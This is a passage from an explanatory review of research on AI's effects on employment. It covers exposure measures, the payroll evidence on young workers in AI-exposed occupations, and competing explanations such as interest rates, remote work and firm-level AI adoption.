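Mouchel and colleagues call this a choice "that no data can settle", because it depends on how much weight to give software that doesn't exist yet. The choice matters less for studies that compare the top and bottom groups, since a change that raises most scores can leave the ranking much the same. Massenkoff and McCrory tried many alternative definitions and found that the ranking of jobs barely changed.

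The rankings agree mainly because every measure separates office work from manual work. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) compares a new set of scores with the standard ones and reports a correlation of about 0.91, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Among tasks with no physical obstacle to AI, the correlation falls to between 0.38 and 0.43. So researchers agree that accountants are more exposed than roofers, but disagree about which office workers are most exposed. Mouchel and colleagues, who had newer models rescore every task, raised the exposure score for paralegals from 0.53 to 0.86 and cut the score for court reporters from 0.96 to 0.21. If AI is displacing paralegals but not court reporters, a study that treats all office workers as one exposed group will understate the effect on paralegals.

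Exposure scores also depend on which AI model does the scoring. Lund and colleagues describe an experiment in which three recent models applied the *GPTs are GPTs* rules, and the highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest.

Records of actual use avoid some of this guesswork, but the users of one chatbot are not typical workers. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) report that computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of American jobs but 32% of consumer conversations with Claude. They ran the same employment analysis on ten exposure measures built from different chatbot data, using census survey records for 2015 to 2024. The largest estimated effect was 1.9 times the smallest. Measures based on Claude's consumer conversations showed exposed workers losing employment, but those based on its business traffic showed a gain too small to distinguish from zero.

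This problem can make AI appear to reduce employment when it hasn't. If programmers dominate a measure, exposed workers will appear to do badly whenever the technology industry slumps, whatever the reason. When Yin and Ogut reweighted one measure based on Claude to match each occupation's share of the workforce, the estimated employment loss shrank by 93%. Usage data can also hide displacement. If a firm closes its translation department, the translators stop using chatbots at work, and their occupation looks less exposed.

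### Differences in pay, education and sensitivity to the economy

Even if everyone agreed on which workers were exposed to AI, those workers would still be very different from the rest. Massenkoff and McCrory found that just before ChatGPT's release, the most exposed workers earned 47% more than those with no exposure, and 17.4% of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed. Economic changes unrelated to AI can therefore affect the two groups differently.

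The result may even depend on whether economists count percentage points or proportions. Suppose unemployment in 2022 was 2% among the most exposed workers and 5% among the least exposed (both figures are invented but plausible). SIEPR's increases would then look like this:

| | 2022 | Increase | Proportional increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed | 2% | 0.77 points | 39% |
| Least exposed | 5% | 0.85 points | 17% |

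Unemployment rose by slightly more percentage points among the least exposed workers, but by a much larger proportion among the most exposed. In the 2008–09 recession, unemployment roughly doubled both for graduates and for people who had not finished high school, even though those without a high school diploma started from a far higher rate. If an ordinary slowdown works that way, it should add more percentage points to unemployment among the least exposed. Nearly equal increases would then mean that exposed workers had done worse than expected, which a comparison in percentage points would hide. This is a good reason not to treat SIEPR's result as proof that AI had no effect.

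Differences in sensitivity to interest rates can have the opposite effect. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) used records from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate how likely people in each broad group of occupations were to claim unemployment benefit. In the most exposed groups, the risk began rising in early 2022, around when interest rates began to rise and months before ChatGPT's release. It then levelled off.

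Frank and colleagues found a large and highly significant increase in risk for exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release when they left interest rates out of their model. The increase was no longer significant once they allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates. An economist who ignored interest rates could therefore mistake their effect for AI's. The adjustment might also remove some of AI's real effect, because rates stayed high for much of the time AI was spreading. The timing is stronger evidence against ChatGPT as the cause, because the increase began before anyone could use it.

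Brookings' review lists other differences that might explain why exposed occupations have fared differently, including over-hiring during the pandemic, suitability for remote work, and reliance on immigrant workers. Lower immigration may have created part of the apparent effect of AI by leaving fewer people to compete for jobs on building sites and in restaurants. That would hold down unemployment among the least exposed workers and make office workers look worse off by comparison. Building data centres has the same result when it creates jobs for electricians.

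### People who leave the exposed group

Eckhardt and Goldschlag also followed workers over a year to check whether displaced people were leaving the labour force or changing occupation. The most exposed workers were the least likely to leave the labour force, and the share who left had been roughly flat since 2022. They were no more likely to change occupation than in mid-2022, and their moves into less exposed occupations remained well below the 2018 level. These results make it unlikely that large numbers of displaced workers left the labour force or changed occupation unnoticed before 2025. They don't cover the past year and a half, when unemployment among exposed workers rose faster.

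Classifying unemployed people by their last job causes a problem that these checks don't solve. A copywriter who loses her job to AI, works in a warehouse for three months and is then laid off counts as an unemployed warehouse worker. A graduate who waited tables at university and now can't find an office job counts as an unemployed waiter. In both cases, weak demand for office workers raises unemployment in the *unexposed* group, which can hide an effect of AI or even make it appear reversed.

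People who have never worked are in neither group. Eckhardt and Goldschlag calculate that new entrants make up about 10% of the unemployed, which would have been almost 700,000 people in November 2026. Most of them would probably be looking for work with or without AI. But their total number is larger than Massenkoff and McCrory's detection limit, so even a substantial rise in unemployment among new entrants could go unnoticed in a comparison by occupation.

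In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found that counting graduates who want a job but aren't looking for one adds nearly two percentage points to recent graduates' unemployment rate. Even on this wider definition, they found no statistically significant rise in summer 2026, so there is little sign that the group the official rate misses has suddenly grown.

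Unemployment benefit records can't fully replace the household survey. Independent contractors and people without recent work often can't claim benefits, and in some years most unemployed people did not apply (Beech 2026, *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*). But fewer people answer the survey than a decade ago, and it is hard to use for single occupations such as programming.

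### Effects that reach both groups

The comparison measures only the difference between exposed and unexposed workers, so any effect that AI has on both groups equally cancels out. This can happen when displaced office workers compete for jobs that unexposed workers would otherwise get. Suppose each group has 40 million people and AI eliminates 800,000 jobs in the exposed group. Half of the people who lose those jobs stay unemployed. The other 400,000 take jobs in shops and warehouses that would have gone to people in the unexposed group, who are unemployed instead.

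| | Extra unemployed | Change in unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed group | 400,000 | +1 point |
| Unexposed group | 400,000 | +1 point |
| Estimated effect | | 0 |

Suppose AI has put 800,000 more people out of work, but unemployment has risen equally among workers exposed to AI and other workers. Comparing the two groups would then give an estimated effect of zero. In practice, some displaced workers would take jobs that employers had been struggling to fill, so the estimate would not fall all the way to zero.

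When AI does part of one employee's work, the firm may also cut a different employee's job. Eckhardt and Goldschlag imagine a firm with one highly skilled employee and two less skilled ones. AI takes over a third of the skilled employee's tasks, and the firm fills the spare time with work that one of the others used to do. The person who loses a job may be in an occupation with a low exposure score. To look for this, Eckhardt and Goldschlag compared whole industries and found that employment had grown steadily after the pandemic in those with the most exposed workers. That counts against widespread cuts of this kind up to 2025, though rising demand could have offset smaller ones.

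National totals limit how much can cancel out in this way. The 800,000 people in the example would raise the American unemployment rate by almost half a percentage point, and other changes in the economy could easily hide a rise of that size. With unemployment at 4.0%, an increase of several million unemployed people would be much harder to hide.

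## Looking at entry-level hiring

Comparisons between whole occupations have found little sign that AI is replacing workers, but they could easily miss a fall in hiring among people just starting work. Most of the evidence that AI has already reduced hiring is about workers aged 22 to 25.

### Why hiring stops before layoffs start

An employer that needs fewer people can usually shrink without dismissing anyone. American workers quit at a rate of about 2% a month, so a typical firm that stops replacing them has 5% fewer workers within three months. Layoffs require severance pay, damage goodwill, and remove people who know the firm's customers and systems. Leaving a position empty costs less and is easy to reverse if the AI works less well than expected.

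Some employers described this kind of caution to the regional Federal Reserve banks around the start of 2026. According to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026), firms in the Cleveland district were requiring approval to refill positions and using technology to limit hiring. One IT services firm had paused its hiring plans while it considered using AI instead.

A hiring freeze affects new entrants first because they don't already have jobs. Fairlie and Wu point out that this can happen even when firms displace few of their existing workers. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) show in *Looking for the Ladder* that age statistics then magnify the effect. They imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 that hires and dismisses nobody for a year. The 22–25 group shrinks by a quarter because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds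 arrive. The 26–29 group stays the same size because the new 26-year-olds replace the 29-year-olds who turn 30.

Employment among the youngest workers can fall sharply when firms freeze hiring at every level, whatever the reason. To learn anything about AI's effect, researchers have to compare young people in occupations exposed to AI with young people in other occupations.

### The payroll study

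The best-known comparison of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which the three Stanford economists first published in August 2025 and revised a year later. They use records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for firms employing over 26 million Americans. They track the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month, and sort occupations into fifths by their exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs*.

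The revised study reports six facts:

1. There is no sign of economy-wide displacement. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.
2. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in less exposed ones. There is no such gap among older, experienced workers.
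3. The gap has widened, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.
4. It comes from reduced hiring. Young workers in the most exposed occupations have become less likely to leave their jobs since 2022, and their departure rate fell at least as much as in the least exposed occupations.
5. The declines occurred mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Where they use it to assist their own work, employment was flat or rising.
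6. Firms have adjusted the number of people they employ much more than they have adjusted base pay.

For the fifth fact, the economists used Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. In occupations where automated use was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between occupations, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less. The effect shrank steadily with age and was close to zero for workers over 40. This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because it is hard to see why higher interest rates would particularly affect jobs in which people hand whole tasks to a chatbot. But it relies on Claude to judge which conversations count as automation, and on one chatbot's users to represent all chatbot users.

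Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused these changes. They call their facts "early, descriptive indicators" and say more research is needed to separate the effects of AI from those of other developments in the same years.

### Where the 19% comes from

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, they would have 1.10 times as many young workers as at the start. They have 0.89 times as many:

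0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

That is 81% of the number needed to keep pace, a shortfall of 19%. Exposed occupations employed about 57% of the young workers in the sample at the start, so the same calculation for every 100 young workers looks like this:

| | November 2022 | June 2026 | June 2026 if exposed jobs had kept pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed occupations | 57 | 51 | 63 |
| Less exposed occupations | 43 | 47 | 47 |
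| All young workers | 100 | 98 | 110 |

Twelve workers are missing from the exposed occupations, but total employment of young people fell by only two. The 19% therefore measures how far employment in two groups of jobs has diverged, not the share of young people who lost work.

It could also overstate the loss in exposed occupations. A graduate who can't find an office job and becomes a physical therapy aide lowers employment in exposed occupations and raises it in the less exposed ones they are compared with. If all the growth in less exposed jobs came from such graduates, those jobs would not otherwise have grown, and the shortfall would be 11%. The shortfall is probably closer to 19%, because older workers' employment in less exposed occupations also grew, by 5% to 16% depending on age.

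Earlier versions of the study reported a gap of 13%, using data up to July 2025, and then 16%, in the November 2025 version (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025, *Canaries in the Coal Mine*). The gap has grown more slowly than the sequence 13, 16, 19 suggests, because the first two figures were calculated differently. They compare more and less exposed young workers within the same firm in the same month, so if a bank halves all its hiring because its loans have gone bad, that drop isn't counted as an effect of AI. The 19% is not adjusted for firm-wide changes like this. On the simpler measure, the gap was already 15% when the headline figure was 13%.

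The economists say they switched to the simpler figure because it requires no modelling choices. But the within-firm comparison was the more demanding test, and its results have become less secure. In *No Widespread Displacement*, a summary published with the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report that they improved how they match job titles to occupations. The within-firm estimates still point the same way but now depend more on how the economists set up the calculation.

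### Whether the decline began before ChatGPT

Iscenko and Curto Millet, economists at Google, argue that entry-level employment began falling too early for AI to have caused it. In 238 million American job postings, they found that vacancies in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. Employment falls some time after vacancies do, because existing workers leave gradually. On their account, the drop in young employment that began around November 2022 was the delayed result of a hiring freeze that spring.

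They also doubt that firms could have replaced anyone so quickly. Almost half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI first let companies build ChatGPT's technology into their own software in March of that year, and it didn't launch a version with corporate data protections until August. At the end of 2023, fewer than 10% of large American businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months.

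Data on individual graduates show a similar sequence. Frank and colleagues studied 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles to see which graduating classes got the most AI-exposed jobs. The classes of 2013 to 2020 followed nearly identical paths in their first two years. The classes of 2021 and 2022 got a smaller share of these jobs, but the shortfall began months before ChatGPT's release and hardly changed afterwards. These two classes also got fewer well-paid jobs of other kinds, so the shortfall wasn't limited to AI-exposed work.

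Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen conceded part of this in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026). In the within-firm comparison, the relative decline for the most exposed young workers becomes significant only in 2024. They accept that something other than AI probably caused at least part of the earlier fall.

The August revision also traces the position of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, back to 2018. It rose by about 13 percentage points by mid-2020, because office workers could work from home while restaurants closed. By November 2022 it had fallen back to its pre-pandemic level, and by mid-2026 it was about 17 points below that. If employers had only been undoing a pandemic boom, the decline should have stopped at the pre-pandemic level.

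The critics are probably right about 2022 and most of 2023, when few firms had put AI to serious use. Their explanation works less well for the later years. The gap grew from 15% to 19% between July 2025 and June 2026. The Google economists' data on job postings end in August 2025, and Frank and colleagues' record of first jobs ends in December 2024, so neither covers most of that period. Brynjolfsson has been careful about what the continued widening means, telling Fortune (2026), "Whatever it is, it's not going away."

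### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

Iscenko and Curto Millet attribute the drop in job postings to the Federal Reserve, which began raising interest rates in March 2022, just as postings began to fall. They regard information, finance and professional services as especially sensitive to borrowing costs and economic uncertainty. These industries employ about 38% of workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth.

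Both sides cite a 2020 study by Gregor Zens and two colleagues of how interest rates affect different occupations, but they draw opposite conclusions from it. The Google economists note its finding that rate rises hit workers with easily automated tasks harder. Brynjolfsson and colleagues matched its estimates to the occupations in their own study and found that jobs exposed to AI are on average less exposed to interest rates. Construction, for example, depends on cheap loans but hardly uses chatbots. Their result barely changed when they accounted for interest rates.

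That reply is weaker than it looks because the study's estimates predate 2020 and mostly reflect how rates affect industries that make goods. They may miss what happened in 2022 to software companies that had relied on funding that was easy to get when rates were low. The better argument against interest rates as the explanation is that the gap kept widening as rates stopped rising and then fell.

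Pandemic over-hiring is a related explanation. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that technology industry employment grew sharply in the early 2020s and has softened over the past three years. A 2022 tax change also made software developers more expensive by requiring companies to spread the deduction for their salaries over five years. But only about one young graduate in ten works in technology. The gap barely changed when Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed computer occupations from the data, and it shrank only slightly when they removed technology firms. Over-hiring outside technology remains a possible explanation, though its effects should have faded by now.

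The Harvard economist David Deming thinks remote work explains weak entry-level hiring better than AI does. He told Gaines (2026), in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job*, that employers have less reason to hire beginners when they would have to train them remotely and can recruit experienced people from anywhere in the country. A New York Fed analysis likewise found that remote work explained more of the rise in unemployment among young graduates than AI did.

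The effects of remote work on hiring are hard to separate from those of AI because the same jobs tend to be suited to both. Accountants and programmers can do their jobs from home and with help from a chatbot, but roofers can't. British Progress' *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story* describes a study by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler that measured exposure to both remote work and AI. A one-standard-deviation increase in either was associated with a fall of 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. The link with AI weakened considerably once they accounted for remote work.

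Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could on the ADP records and still found the link with AI. They attribute the disagreement to Lambert and Schindler's use of online profiles and job postings. The ADP records also show employment of young people falling in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists. Remote work can't explain those declines, so it is probably a partial cause at most.

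### What happens after allowing for education

The payroll result weakens most when the economists compare occupations with similar shares of graduates. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth between November 2022 and June 2026. The columns cover firms with continuous records since 2018 and firms with continuous records since 2021.

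| Allowing for | Firms since 2018 | Firms since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | −19.3 points |
| Interest-rate exposure | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

None of the estimates in the last two rows is significant at the usual 5% level. A reader could conclude that AI is not the cause and that employers have become less willing to hire graduates for other reasons, perhaps because pandemic schooling left them less well prepared.

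Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI may be hurting entry-level workers because of the kind of knowledge their education gives them. Chatbots learn from text, so they are good at *codified knowledge*, which people can write down and teach in a classroom. Most of what new graduates know is of this kind. Controlling for education would then remove part of the effect that the study is trying to measure. They treat the estimates with and without this control as the two ends of a range.

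For firms with records since 2018, the margin of error on the estimated 9.1-point decline runs from a decline of about 19 points to a gain of about 1, so the data are compatible with both no effect and the full decline originally estimated. The range is this wide partly because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, which leaves hardly any unexposed graduate jobs to compare with the exposed ones.

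A decline in the quality of graduates can't explain what happened in jobs that don't require a degree. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers are graduates, employment of young workers fell in the jobs most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed, and workers up to the age of 30 showed some of the same split. In occupations where more than 70% are graduates, however, employment of young workers fell across the board, with little difference by exposure. Something seems to have gone wrong for graduates in general, in addition to any effect of AI.

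Frank and colleagues give another reason to doubt that AI has made a university education less useful. They used 3 million course syllabi to estimate how much each graduate had studied skills that AI also has. After ChatGPT's release, graduates with more of this coursework found their first jobs slightly faster. Students who choose such courses may differ in other ways, but if employers had stopped wanting those skills, one would expect these graduates to take longer to find work.

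### Pay, and the hiring of older workers

Soon after the first version of the study appeared, Noah Smith objected on Noahpinion that pay had not fallen. If employers want fewer young programmers, those looking for work should have to accept less money.

Base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, which matter most in these occupations, and employers rarely cut salaries even in a slump. Averages can also mislead, because when a firm stops hiring its lowest-paid juniors, the average salary of its young staff rises. To avoid this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked separately at people who stayed in the same firm and at new hires. Among those who stayed, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, at all ages. Starting pay for young recruits showed no clear connection with exposure. This second result counts against the view that demand for young workers has collapsed, because it is easier to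 offer a newcomer less than to cut an existing salary.

Smith also suspects that economists picked out whichever group was doing badly. He asks why companies would rush to hire 40-year-olds in the same occupations if AI does the work.

Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed occupations grew by about 10%, but employers may not be rushing to hire them. The revised study shows that hiring rates have fallen at every age. This group can grow without a surge in hiring because fewer people are leaving and younger colleagues keep turning 35.

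AI could also plausibly lead firms to value older workers more. In an update to his post, Smith credits the economist Joshua Gans with the idea that AI replaces formal education but makes experience more useful, because someone has to know when the AI is wrong. This fits a finding by Dallas Fed economists that wages are rising in exposed occupations that reward experience. But Gans offered his explanation after seeing the result, so it is less convincing than a prediction would have been.

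Brynjolfsson and colleagues named their group in August 2025, and the gap grew over the following year. This is the best answer to the charge of picking a group, because a pattern found by searching through many groups usually fades when new data arrive. The researchers also repeated the analysis with five other exposure measures, as Smith had recommended, and employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell by 10% to 13% under each. The pattern is therefore very unlikely to be a fluke, although a lasting cause other than AI could also explain these results.

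### Evidence from other data

The gap is much smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. ADP's clients include proportionally more large firms and manufacturers, and fewer shops and restaurants, than the economy as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their result against the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by 13.2 percentage points in the ADP records but only 2.2 points in the survey, an increase too small to distinguish from zero.

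Most of the disagreement comes from one part of the economy:

| | ADP | American Community Survey |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | −13.2 points | −2.2 points |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |

In professional, information and financial services, the office work people usually worry about, the two sources agree closely. In schools, hospitals and government, the survey shows exposed young workers doing far *better* than unexposed ones. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey answers explain only part of this. The 19% figure should therefore not be applied to the whole country, but a large relative decline in those office sectors is much better supported.

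*You’re (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses government records that link employers to their workers. The records don't list occupations, so Tucker compared industries within each state. In the most exposed fifth of industries, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, but it held steady in less exposed industries. Reduced hiring was again the main cause. Tucker estimates that interest-rate shocks could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline.

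This confirms that the pattern extends beyond ADP's clients, but AI doesn't easily explain its timing. Hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release, before firms could realistically have reorganised work around it. Tucker also found some evidence of earlier shifts around the start of the pandemic.

In a study for Anthropic based on a household survey, Massenkoff and McCrory found that the rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds start jobs in occupations exposed to AI has fallen 14% since 2022. About 2% of young people a month start a job in an occupation with no exposure, and that rate has held steady. The rate for the most exposed occupations has dropped by about half a percentage point, and the two rates visibly diverged in 2024. Workers over 25 show no such fall. The result is only just statistically significant, and some of those young people may have stayed in their existing jobs or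 gone back to university. But the 2024 date matches the one Brynjolfsson and colleagues got from their within-firm comparison, and it is a much more believable start for an AI effect than 2022.

In Britain, the economist Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London compared firms and occupations before and after ChatGPT's release. He told Singh (2026), in *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*, that those more and less exposed to AI had followed similar trends until the release, then gradually diverged. Exposed firms hired fewer people and employed fewer juniors, and pay fell too, mostly in high-wage industries. King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026) describes a later analysis of job postings in 39 countries, in which postings for highly exposed occupations fell by 6.1% on average. Interest rates also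 rose steeply in Britain and many other countries in 2022, so similar results across countries don't rule out higher rates as a cause.

Klein Teeselink thinks his own result "could all just reflect uncertainty", with firms hiring less because they don't know whether they will need people in a few years. In that case AI would be reducing hiring without replacing anyone, because it wouldn't be doing the work. The IT firm that paused hiring while it thought about AI is an example. Unlike a firm that had automated the work, such firms would have to start hiring again if the technology disappointed them.

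### Graduate unemployment in 2026

Unemployment among recent graduates rose 1.6 percentage points in three years, to 5.6% in early 2026, according to SIEPR. Gaines reports a New York Fed figure of 5.7% for June, when the rate for all workers was 4.1%. In a survey by the job site ZipRecruiter, 47% of recent graduates said AI had already affected hiring in their field. But unemployment has also risen over the past three years among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. The Economic Policy Institute takes this as a sign that AI is not the main cause.

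Fairlie and Wu looked for a jump in unemployment among young graduates in the summer of 2026. They chose June to August because most new graduates start looking for work then, and unemployment among young graduates is normally almost two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year. They also reasoned that 2026 might be the first year in which enough firms used AI for an effect to show. They found no significant rise among graduates aged 22 to 25 compared with the previous four summers, with older graduates or with young people without degrees. They did find some sign that unemployment had risen more in occupations suited to remote work.

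This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in the market for new graduates, but weaker evidence against a slow decline. The ADP gap was already opening during the summers that Fairlie and Wu used for comparison, so their baseline would already include part of a gradual effect. Also, a graduate who settles for a café job counts as employed. Such moves would fit the payroll data, in which young people's employment fell in exposed jobs, rose in others and barely changed overall.

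### How little this would move the national total

Even if AI caused all of the entry-level job losses, the effect on national unemployment would be tiny. In *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, a Dallas Fed article, Atkinson and Yamco looked at people aged 20 to 24 in the household survey. The share employed in the most exposed third of occupations fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. It fell because fewer young people were moving straight into these jobs from outside the labour force, for example from university, and not because of layoffs.

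People aged 20 to 24 make up about 9% of the labour force:

0.9% × 9% ≈ 0.08%

Atkinson and Yamco round this to a rise of 0.1 percentage points in national unemployment, which assumes that every missing worker became unemployed. In a labour force of 170 million, 0.08% is about 140,000 people, far too few for the household survey to detect reliably. If AI had shut them all out of office work over those three years, the national unemployment rate would be 4.0% instead of 3.9%.

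## Asking what happens at firms that use AI

The studies of young workers sort jobs by what AI could do or by how people across the country use it. They can show that banks employ fewer junior analysts than before, but not whether the banks that cut back are the ones using AI. A few researchers have linked individual firms' use of AI to their later headcount. If AI explains the fall in entry-level hiring, hiring should have fallen more at firms that use AI than at similar firms that don't.

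### Danish workplaces

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, ran this test in Denmark. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations where chatbots can save time, including accountants, software developers, customer support staff and teachers. They linked the answers to government records of pay and hours up to December 2024. About 43% of the workplaces encouraged staff to use chatbots.

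After ChatGPT's release, total hours changed by about the same amount at these workplaces as at the others. The estimate is precise enough to rule out a difference of more than 2%. Early-career employment fell in several of the 11 occupations, as it did in the United States, but no faster where employers encouraged chatbots. The margin of error allows for a drop of at most a third of a percentage point in young workers' share of jobs at those workplaces. Since they make up 43% of the total, the largest effect on the overall share is:

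0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points

The overall share fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from roughly 8%. Employers' adoption of chatbots can therefore explain at most about a quarter of the decline, and the best estimate is that it explains none.

The true limit is probably somewhat higher, because people at the other workplaces use chatbots too. Even where employers offered no encouragement, software or training, 7% of workers used a chatbot daily, compared with 18% where employers encouraged it. If chatbots reduced employment in proportion to daily use, comparing the two groups of workplaces would pick up only about 60% of the effect. It would also miss employers who hire fewer people because they expect AI to do the work later, which is how Klein Teeselink interprets his British results. Humlum and Vestergaard accept that such caution would push their estimates towards zero. Their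 records also end before the American payroll gap grew from 15% to 19%.

Chatbots did change the work. At workplaces that encouraged their use and provided both a company chatbot and training, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks. Up to about 17% had taken on new ones, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use. Some of this work adds little to output. For example, teachers reported spending time detecting homework written by AI.

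Evidence from Denmark may apply better to American jobs than to American wages. Makridis and Johnston, who study American industries, point out that collective bargaining covers roughly 82% of Danish workers but only about 12% of American workers, so Danish pay may respond less to AI. But Danish employers can hire and fire about as cheaply as American ones, so they had little reason to keep people they no longer needed.

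### Junior staff at American firms

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, studied the résumés of 62 million American workers at 285,000 firms and reached a different conclusion. They counted a firm as an adopter once it advertised for someone to integrate generative AI into its operations. Junior employment at adopters then fell sharply compared with other firms, while senior employment hardly changed. In a May 2026 revision that covers 65 million workers, they argue that AI takes over junior tasks and lets firms do the same work with fewer people.

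The two studies may disagree because they define adoption differently. A company that recruits an AI integrator is probably planning to reorganise its work, whereas a Danish employer that encourages the use of chatbots may have done little more than email its staff about them. That would make the American study the better test of serious adoption, but Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that job advertisements reliably show which firms use AI. A firm that recruits AI specialists may also be moving towards experienced staff for other reasons, such as remote work.

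### Firms that spend the most on AI

*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) measures AI adoption by firms' payments to AI vendors. The payment data come from Ramp, a company that handles corporate cards and bills, and the headcounts come from Revelio Labs, which compiles online professional profiles. The combined data cover 21,559 American firms. A firm counts as an adopter once it has spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row.

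The economists ranked adopters by AI spending per employee in those three months. They compared each firm with others in the same spending group that had not yet adopted AI but later did.

| | Top third by spending | Other adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 1,664 | 3,969 |
| Average staff before adoption | 27 | 193 |
| Monthly AI spending per employee | $33.67 | $2.78 |
| Effect on headcount over two years | +10.2% | −0.6% (not significant) |
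| Effect on entry-level headcount | +12.0% | −1.7% (not significant) |

The study doesn't show that adopters as a whole added jobs, although ITIF treats it as strong evidence that AI helps workers instead of replacing them. The 10.2% that supporters of AI adoption usually quote describes only the heavy spenders, which are small firms with about 44,000 employees in total. The other adopters have about 768,000. If every firm had changed by its group's average, the heavy spenders would have added about 4,500 jobs and the others would have lost about 4,600. The estimate for the others is very uncertain, with a margin of error that runs from a loss of 28,000 jobs to a gain of 20,000.

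Ramp's customers are not typical employers either. SIEPR notes that they skew towards technology firms. Venture capitalists back 34% of the adopters in the study and under 10% of the firms that never adopted. When the economists split the results by sector, the increase was statistically significant only in information, which includes software and media companies.

Ramp also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells AI products and processes payments for them. The trade publication HRD calls it an "AI finance platform" in *Companies spending most on AI are hiring faster than everyone else*. Two of the three economists work at Ramp, and the third works for Revelio. Ramp's announcement, *Companies hire more after AI adoption*, gives the 10% figure for companies that "invest heavily in AI", but the headline omits that condition. To their credit, Kharazian and colleagues publish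 the weaker results and failed checks alongside the headline number.

### Growing firms are likelier to buy AI

Firms that are already expanding have more money for new software and more reason to try it. In the year before adoption, the typical heavy spender's headcount grew by 8.9%, compared with 1.6% at firms that never adopted. Kharazian and colleagues tried to correct for this by using later adopters as their comparison group, but it did not fully work. Heavy spenders' total headcount still differed significantly from the comparison group's in 3 of 11 months before adoption. Chance alone would usually produce at most one such month.

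Even if two firms grew at the same pace before one adopted AI, that would not show that AI caused a later difference in growth. Suppose a start-up raises $10 million in January, buys AI subscriptions in February and doubles its staff over the next year. A similar start-up raises its money and buys AI a year later. The two grow at the same pace until the first January, and then the first start-up grows faster. A researcher who sees only headcount and AI payments would credit the faster growth to AI, even if the funding caused it.

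The size of the estimated effect makes this kind of explanation more likely. Headcount at the heavy spenders was about 2% higher than expected three months after adoption, 21% higher after a year and 32% higher after 18 months. Kharazian and colleagues suggest that the effect grew because firms were learning to use the tools. But the average firm in this group initially spent only about $900 a month on AI, and it seems unlikely that this alone led it to employ a third more people within 18 months.

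*AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, a Federal Reserve note by Liu and Webber (2026), examined online job postings by more than a million firms from September 2023 to November 2025. Liu and Webber measured adoption by the share of a firm's earlier postings that asked for AI or machine-learning skills, which averaged 1.6%. An AI share of that size was associated with 0.13% more job postings a month later, 0.04% more after six months and no more after a year. They call these "precisely-estimated null effects" and do not claim that the relationship is causal.

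The difference fades within a year, probably because firms advertise for AI specialists when they are hiring many other workers too. If AI made firms grow, the difference should widen as they learned to use it.

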